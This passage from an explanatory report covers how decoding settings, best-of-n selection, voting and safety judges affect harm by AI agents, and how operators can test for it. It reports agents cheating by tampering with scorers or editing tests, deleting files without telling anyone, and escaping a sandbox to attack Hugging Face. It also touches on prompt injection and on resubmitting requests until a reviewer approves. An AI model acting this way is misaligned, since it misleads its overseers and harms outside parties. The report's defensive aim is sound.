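| 100 | 37% | 99.9% | almost 100% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 0.07% | almost 100% |

When the judge chooses among whole runs of 1,000 steps, the candidates almost never include one without a mistake. Choosing at each step lets the judge reject a mistake without discarding the other 999 good steps.

But selection at every step also compounds the judge's mistakes. The agent that deletes a live database while freeing disk space must make four bad choices, each with a probability of 0.30, so without selection it deletes the database in 0.8% of runs. Suppose the judge picks whatever frees the most space. If it chooses among 16 complete runs, the deletion rate rises to 12.2%, within the 16-fold limit. If it chooses among 16 candidates at each of the four steps, the candidates almost always include the bad option, and the agent deletes the database in 98.7% of runs.

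Selecting among n candidates at each of H steps can make a particular sequence of actions up to n^H times as likely. With 16 candidates at each of four steps, the limit is 65,536 times, compared with 16 for a single selection. Beirami and colleagues prove a corresponding bound on KL divergence, which grows in proportion to the number of selections. A hundred selections with n = 16 allow up to 184 nats. They also note that selecting block by block can match the results of ordinary best-of-n with about a tenth as many samples, so frequent selection has a strong effect whether the judge is right or wrong.

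The compounding matters only for some kinds of harm. If a single bad step is enough, and each step carries the same small risk, a judge that always favors harm is about as likely to cause it by choosing among samples at each step as by choosing among whole runs. With a 0.01% risk at each of 100 steps and n = 16, both methods give about a 15% chance of harm. The methods differ when harm takes several steps that each look harmless. A judge that sees only one step at a time may then have no basis for rejecting any of them, while a judge that reads the whole run can assess their combined effect.

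Selection is most frequent when it happens at each token. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) tested a method that adds a judge's score to every token choice. As the weight on that score increased, the average reward rose, but the share of answers that GPT-4 rated as at least equal to a comparison answer fell below 40%. A tight cap on the reward for each token prevented this drop.

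The risk from quantilization also compounds over multiple steps. Picking from the top 10% at each of ten steps can make a harmful sequence up to ten billion times more likely. The Alignment Forum post *Quantilal Control for Finite MDPs* extends quantilization to sequences of decisions and gives an efficient algorithm, but it assumes a finite set of states. A language model's state includes its whole context, so in practice there are far too many states to list.

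### Selection has to come before the action

A chatbot's rejected outputs are discarded unread, but an agent's rejected runs may already have sent emails or moved money. If 1% of runs make a harmful payment and the operator carries out 16 runs before choosing one, the chance of at least one harmful payment is 14.9%, no matter how well the judge chooses.

Choosing among complete runs therefore works only where the effects of the rejected runs can be discarded or undone. A programming agent can work on 16 copies of a project, and the operator can keep one and delete the rest. If the agent changes a database, the operator can restore a backup between attempts. A system can't send a customer 16 emails and then undo 15 of them, though it can still draft 16 and send one.

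For irreversible actions, the software has to wait to run any candidate command until the judge has chosen one. The judge then sees only the text of each command, but whether deleting a folder is harmless may depend on what is in it. The judge may therefore need to inspect the folder first or run the command on a copy. It also needs an option to reject every candidate, because basic best-of-n always returns one, even when all 16 commands would delete the database.

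### Majority voting

Majority voting needs no judge. The system draws several answers and returns the most common one, which works when answers are easy to compare, such as "refuse" or "comply," or the number of the account to close. If the answers are independent, the chance of ending up with the harmful one depends on which side of 50% it starts:

| Chance of harm in one answer | 3 votes | 15 votes | 101 votes |
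|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.03% | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 40% | 35% | 21% | 2% |
| 60% | 65% | 79% | 98% |

Voting reduces errors that vary between samples but makes systematic failures more frequent, much as lowering the temperature does. Hägele and colleagues' ensembles had a similar limitation, because averaging reduced variance but left bias unchanged.

Voting does have an advantage over greedy decoding, because it chooses the most common final decision instead of the most probable token at each step. In the earlier example, one first move had a probability of 0.4 and always failed, while three others had a probability of 0.2 each and always succeeded. Greedy decoding always chose the first move, so it failed every time. If the three successful moves lead to the same final answer, a vote among 15 runs fails only 21% of the time.

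An agent could also treat disagreement among its samples as a warning, by drawing five decisions and acting only if all five agree. If the harmful option has a 60% probability in each draw, the agent takes it only 7.8% of the time, takes the safe option 1% of the time, and otherwise stops, perhaps to ask a person. The rule does little if that probability is 99%, because all five decisions then agree on the harmful option 95% of the time.

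### Safety judges and the cost of extra samples

Most measurements of over-optimization concern mathematics or general preferences. They show what a flawed judge can do, but systems that select answers with safety judges could have higher or lower harm rates than these measurements suggest. In one of the few relevant tests, *Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Preference Re-ranking* (2025) sampled four answers to each prompt in two sets of safety prompts. Selecting with a score from the reward model's last layer gave more toxic answers than selecting with a weighted combination of all its layers. The paper's discussion of individual harm categories appears to state the reverse, so the result is only weak evidence that the combination is safer. An idealized judge that used the best layer for each answer did better than the combination, so the four answers often included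 a safer one that the combination didn't pick.

Among one model's answers that human labeling counted as harmful, Kaya's judge missed at least 45%. If a judge with a 45% miss rate scored the missed answers the same as safe ones, best-of-16 would reduce a 1% harm rate to about 0.45%. If it scored them above safe ones, the rate would rise to about 7%. A tester would therefore have to check how the missed answers rank against safe ones, as well as how many the judge misses.

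A judge that rewards helpfulness may well rank unsafe answers first, because a detailed answer to a dangerous request looks more helpful than a refusal. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, best-of-10 sampling with a judge that always favored compliance would have raised the standard Llama model's unsafe rate from 14.4% to 66%. With a judge that ranked unsafe answers last, only the requests that drew ten unsafe answers would still have ended in an unsafe answer.

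Best-of-16 also requires about 16 times as much generated text, plus 16 judgments. The system can generate the candidates in parallel, but the user has to wait for the slowest one and for the judge before seeing any of the response.

When a judge only needs to pass or fail an output, drawing until one passes usually takes much less computation than best-of-n. Beirami and colleagues analyze this method as well. If a share w of outputs passes, the system needs 1/w draws on average, and no kind of output becomes more than 1/w times as likely. With 99% of outputs passing, that is about 1.01 draws. Harmful outputs that the judge misses become only slightly more common, even if it would have scored them highly, because the method uses only whether an output passes. It doesn't look for an especially good output, but that may not matter if the aim is only to avoid a bad one.

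In a long run, the amount of extra sampling depends on which actions need selection. Drawing 16 candidates for every action in a 1,000-action run adds 15,000 candidates. At the rate Anthropic measured, only about eight of those actions would be irreversible, and drawing 16 candidates for those alone would add 120. The software would have to identify those eight in advance, and any it missed would run without selection.

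## Which decoding settings should a deployer choose?

A deployer's options depend first on the model. Operators of several leading commercial models can no longer set temperature, top-p or top-k, but operators who run open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, can still set all three.

### What providers still allow

Google let operators change Gemini 3's temperature but strongly recommended the default of 1.0, for which it said it had optimized the model's reasoning. It warned that lower values "may lead to unexpected behavior, looping, or degraded performance," particularly in complex mathematics and reasoning. Google gave no figures, but the warning is consistent with the loops that Pipis and colleagues found at low temperatures.

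Operators could no longer choose these settings in the next Flash models, Google's faster and cheaper line. According to Google's *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, the model, released in July 2026, runs at a temperature of 1.0, a top-p of 0.95 and a top-k of 64, and the service ignores any other values. It returns no error, so a program that sets T = 0 will keep running at T = 1, and its operator may never notice. Google's *What's new in Gemini 3.8 Flash* tells developers to delete the three settings from their code.

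Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* likewise tells developers to omit temperature, top-p and top-k, and warns that some values make a request fail. OpenAI dropped custom temperature and top-p values for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 (*Changelog*, 2026), and its *Using GPT-6.2* tells developers to omit them for the current models too. Some slightly older models still seem to allow some control. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the settings whenever the model reasons before answering, but GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna can run with reasoning turned off.

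The restriction on reasoning models is older than this. In *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user lists models from early 2025 in a table and notes that reasoning models generally accept no sampling settings.

| Model | Temperature and top-p | Control over reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | Adjustable, but Google recommends T = 1 | Thinking level |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Not adjustable | Low, medium or high |
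| Claude Fable 5.2 | Omit; some values cause an error | Five effort levels |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | Omit | Effort level |
| GPT-6 Sol and Luna | Only with reasoning off | Effort level, including none |

The reasoning control changes how much text the model samples before it answers or acts. It doesn't change how random each draw is, so it can't substitute for temperature.

Developers of open-weight models publish recommended settings but can't enforce them. The recommended temperatures differ and aren't comparable between models, because the outputs of a model with very concentrated probabilities may vary less at a temperature of 1.1 than another model's do at 0.7. Deployers therefore have good reason to start from the developer's recommendation rather than a temperature they habitually use.

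### What outsiders can no longer test

Google gives a reason for its Gemini 3 advice, while Anthropic's and OpenAI's guides give only the instruction. Whatever the motive, the change stops attackers from trying many decoding settings, a method that could make early open models comply, but they can still send the same request repeatedly.

Outside researchers lose more, because they can't compare greedy decoding with sampling on these models or measure how harm changes with temperature. Evidence on both questions will therefore keep coming mostly from open-weight models. OpenAI has also withdrawn token probabilities for GPT-6.2. Jones and colleagues used such probabilities to find prompts with a tiny chance of a harmful answer. Without token probabilities, a researcher would need millions of samples to measure a one-in-a-million chance.

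Anthropic and Google also reject requests in which the user writes the start of the model's reply. Zhang and colleagues used that technique to put models in a harmful state and see whether they recovered. Best-of-n is still possible, but Gemini 3 and later models no longer return several candidates per request, so the operator has to send n requests.

An outsider can still run the same task many times at the provider's fixed settings and count the failures. This is the most useful test for someone who wants to know how a product will behave, and fixed settings remove the risk of testing at one temperature and deploying at another.

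### Choosing the model first

Settings now often come with the model, so it helps to know how much the choice of model matters. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks by satisfying the scoring system without properly doing the job, for example by tampering with the scorer. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion.

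Gray Swan tested 20 models on 25 scenarios. These are some of the results:

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The highest rate in this table is nearly 80 times the lowest, and even among Google's models the highest is eight times the lowest. By comparison, going from greedy decoding to T = 1 produced two to three times as many unsafe answers in Zhang and colleagues' models, and most other experiments found smaller effects.

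These measures are quite different, so the ratios give only a rough idea of scale. Gray Swan counted cheating by agents built on recent models and did not report results by temperature. The temperature experiments mostly counted replies to single harmful requests and mostly used small models. Even two measures of cheating may not be comparable. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK AI Security Institute counts an agent as cheating when it goes outside the task's scope or breaks an explicit rule, and treats its results as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss cases.

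Models ranked next to each other may not differ either. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, with an uncertainty range of 1.2% to 7.8%. But an error of that size would not close the gap between 4.1% and 62.8%. An operator deciding between models that far apart should choose the model before adjusting temperature.

The best model also depends on the job. According to Faisal, Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest in Gray Swan's test of indirect prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. A company whose agent reads email from strangers may care more about that result than about cheating.

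### Testing whole runs

Before testing anything, the operator should list every irreversible action the agent could take. The list should cover everything the agent's permissions allow, which is often more than its job requires. User complaints can suggest entries. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents. A language model labeled 17.2% of them as destructive actions, 6.6% as unauthorized access and 2% as unauthorized communication, and rated 3.4% as causing irreversible or critical harm. Nobody has verified the reports, and people are more likely to post about serious failures than minor ones, so these percentages are not rates for agents in general.

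Deployers should test complete runs, starting with the model developer's recommended settings and using the same prompts, tools, permissions and reasoning level as the real product. Testing single replies would miss loops and early mistakes that affect later steps. Dangerous tools should act on a simulated system, such as a payment service that records transfers but moves no money.

The operator should count harmful actions, flips, loops and recoveries separately. It also helps to sort harmful actions by severity, record how long each loop lasts, and note whether each recovery came before or after an irreversible action. A single score would hide the trade-offs between these outcomes. For example, if a lower temperature halves wrong payments but doubles loops, the overall success rate may not change.

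The operator should then change one setting at a time, since someone who changes both temperature and top-p can't tell which one helped. Trying many settings can also make a harmful one look safe by chance. Suppose five settings each cause harm in 1% of runs, and the operator tests each one in 100 runs. There is a 90% chance that at least one will show no harm and appear to be the safest. The operator should therefore test the chosen setting again on new runs.

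Test results also go out of date. In September 2026 OpenAI fixed a bug that had made two GPT-6 models worse at understanding images, and advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations. The model behind the name "chat-latest" changed three times between August and November. Defaults can also change with a new model. Anthropic notes that a request with no effort level runs at medium on Claude Opus 5.5 but at high on Claude Fable 5.2, and that the change produces no error.

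### How many clean runs are enough?

Suppose an agent completes N test runs without any harm. If the runs are independent and the true harm rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^N. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance is 5%. Any higher rate would make such a clean record even less likely. Solving (1 − p)^N = 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

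| Runs without harm | 95% upper bound on the harm rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

To support an upper limit of 0.1% on the rate of harmful runs, an operator needs about 3,000 runs without harm (2,995 exactly). If one run causes harm, the operator needs about 4,740 runs in total, and if two do, about 6,300. At Anthropic's listed prices for Claude Fable 5.2, a run that reads 200,000 tokens and writes 20,000 costs $2.40 before any discount for repeated text, so 3,000 runs would cost $7,200.

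An agent can fail this test even if its harm rate is below the limit. An agent with a true harm rate of 0.05%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 clean runs. At a rate of 0.01%, the chance is 74%. One harmful run is therefore a reason to investigate and test further, but it doesn't prove that the agent exceeds the limit.

The runs also have to resemble real use. Suppose the agent always causes harm on one task in 200 and never on the others, which is an overall rate of 0.5%. An operator who picks 100 tasks at random and runs each 30 times has a 61% chance of missing every harmful task and seeing 3,000 clean runs. With 3,000 different tasks, the chance of seeing no harm is less than one in a million. Repeating a task is useful for measuring flips, but putting a limit on the overall rate of harm requires many different tasks.

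The upper limit a test can support for the rate of harmful runs also depends on how many of them the judge misses. If it misses 45% and finds no harm in 3,000 runs, the test can't support a limit lower than about 0.18%.

Comparing two settings takes far more runs than checking one. An operator would need about 23,000 runs at each setting to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between harm rates of 0.1% and 0.2%, at the usual 5% significance level. Telling a 5% loop rate from a 10% one takes only about 430 runs at each setting. Most operators will therefore be able to measure temperature's effect on loops but not on their rarest and worst failures. For those, they will have to reason about how the harm arises, or make it difficult to cause at any temperature.

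### A clinic assistant

Consider an invented clinic that uses an open-weight model to handle repeat prescriptions. The agent reads a patient's message, checks the record and submits a refill to the pharmacy, 50,000 times a year. If a patient takes the wrong medicine, nobody can undo it. The developer recommends T = 0.7. Using a copy of its record system with made-up patients, the clinic tests 3,000 requests at that temperature and another 3,000 at T = 0.2:

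| Result | T = 0.7 | T = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refill submitted | 15 runs (0.5%) | 6 runs (0.2%) |
| Agent stuck in a loop | 30 runs (1%) | 120 runs (4%) |

When the agent loops, software stops it and a nurse handles the request, which takes five minutes. Over a year, the lower temperature would cause 1,500 more loops and use 125 more hours of nurses' time. It would also prevent about 150 wrong refills. The evidence for that benefit isn't conclusive, since two equally safe settings would produce a gap this large about 8% of the time. The clinic should still choose T = 0.2, because losing some staff time unnecessarily is less serious than allowing wrong refills that could injure patients.

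The lower temperature still leaves about 100 wrong refills a year, twice what a 0.1% limit would allow. So the clinic has a pharmacist approve each refill before submission. If the pharmacist catches 96% of the errors, 4 wrong refills a year get through at the lower temperature and 10 at the higher one. At that rate, approval reduces wrong refills by a factor of 25, compared with 2.5 for lowering the temperature. People who approve hundreds of correct refills may stop looking closely, so the clinic should occasionally include a deliberately wrong refill to test whether the pharmacist still catches 96% of errors.

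The six failures at T = 0.2 are also worth examining. If most came from records that list an old dose above the current one, they are systematic, and lowering the temperature further would make them more frequent. A few lines of code could compare each refill with the current prescription and block any that differ.

### A research agent in a sandbox

A hypothetical agent tries to make slow programs run faster. It works in a sandbox, a closed computing environment that its operator can reset in seconds. Tests check whether the new program works and is fast enough. At T = 0.2, the agent solves the same 35% of problems every time and never solves the rest. At T = 1, it has a 50% chance on each attempt of solving any given problem in a group that makes up 60% of the total, and it never solves the others.

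| Problems solved | T = 0.2 | T = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| In one run | 35% | 30% |
| In at least one of eight runs | 35% | 60% |

The lower temperature is slightly better if the agent gets a single run, but the higher one solves far more problems if it gets up to eight, because each reset lets the agent try something different. An operator who stops at the first success needs 4.4 runs per problem on average at the higher temperature. If an agent ruins its files at T = 1, the operator only has to do one reset, so a higher rate of such mistakes hardly matters.

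The clinic and the research lab choose different settings because their mistakes have different consequences. A wrong refill causes harm immediately, so the clinic needs fewer mistakes. The lab can reliably recover from almost any bad state in its sandbox, so it can accept more mistakes in exchange for more varied attempts.

The lab still has to guard against cheating. Suppose that on problems it can't solve, the agent secretly edits the tests in 2% of runs. Over eight runs, the chance of at least one edit is 15%. Since this agent can't solve 40% of the problems, about 6% of all problems would end with a false success, or one in eleven of the successes it reports. The lab can prevent this by keeping the tests outside the sandbox, where the agent can't edit them.

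The other is harm outside the sandbox. Faisal recounts that in July 2026, OpenAI agents in a security test escaped an offline sandbox and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A reset can't undo an attack on someone else's computers, and eight runs give an agent eight chances to find a way out. The lab should therefore include any contact with outside systems in its list of irreversible actions, and block that contact in the network rather than rely on a low temperature.

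### When the settings are locked

If the clinic used GPT-6.2 or Claude Fable 5.2, it couldn't lower the temperature, but it could still have the pharmacist approve each refill, which was the more effective measure. Four protections work with any decoding settings.

The most important safeguard is confirmation before irreversible actions. OpenAI's guide includes a sample instruction to stop and ask "before irreversible or destructive actions." That helps, but the model has to recognize such an action, and the surrounding instructions tell it to keep working and not to ask about routine decisions. It is safer to have software hold every command on the operator's list until someone approves it.

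A person can't approve everything in a busy system. Since October 2026, OpenAI has offered automatic review, in which a model approves or denies some of an agent's requests based on their risk and the intent of the conversation. This could handle moderate risks and leave the most serious to people. OpenAI also monitors GPT-6 Astra for misaligned behavior, but these checks run while the agent works, so an alert may arrive after the harm has occurred.

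Ordinary code can detect loops by recording each command with its result and intervening when the same pair has occurred, say, three times. Some repetition is legitimate, such as checking whether a long job has finished, so the operator should exempt those commands or give them a higher limit. An agent may also loop while changing its wording or trying trivial variations. A second check can catch these loops by stopping the run after 30 steps without progress, such as a changed file or a newly passed test.

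In the earlier invented two-state example, a higher temperature shortened the average bad spell from 50 steps to 5 but tripled the number of spells. If software instead ends every spell after five steps, the average spell at the low temperature falls to 4.8 steps, with no additional spells. The agent then spends about 0.5% of its time in the bad state, compared with 1.5% at the higher temperature. Detection can therefore be better than randomness at getting an agent out of loops, although real detectors miss some bad states, particularly false beliefs.

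Once the software has stopped a loop, it can restart the agent from a clean state. It can either cut the conversation off just before the mistake, which leaves everything earlier unchanged, or start a new conversation with a short statement of the task. Deleting only the mistaken steps from the middle of the conversation causes problems with the newest models. GPT-6.2 loses access to its earlier reasoning after such an edit, and OpenAI warns that its answers may get worse. With Claude Fable 5.2, the request fails by default if it includes reasoning that came after the edited part.

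Restarting an agent doesn't undo its earlier actions, however. An agent that paid an invoice before it got stuck may pay it again after the restart if it doesn't know about the first payment. The software should keep its own record of completed irreversible actions, give that record to the new run and refuse duplicates.

Restarts help with failures that vary between runs. If a task fails 30% of the time, three independent attempts all fail only 2.7% of the time. Repeating a task that always fails just wastes money, so the software should hand the task to a person after two or three failed attempts. It also shouldn't restart automatically when the model refuses or a reviewer rejects an action, because resending a request until it's approved is the same method an attacker uses with a harmful request.

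The last protection is to make runs shorter. Suppose an agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance per step of adopting a false belief that it never drops. In a run of 1,000 steps, it holds that belief for about 368 steps on average. If the operator divides the work into ten separate runs of 100 steps, the total falls to about 49. Shorter runs don't make the first mistake any less likely, so they do little for an agent that can cause irreversible harm in one step. They also fail if the agent writes its false belief into the notes for the next run. The handover between runs should consist mainly of things the software can check, such as files, test results and the record of completed actions, with the original instructions copied word for word.
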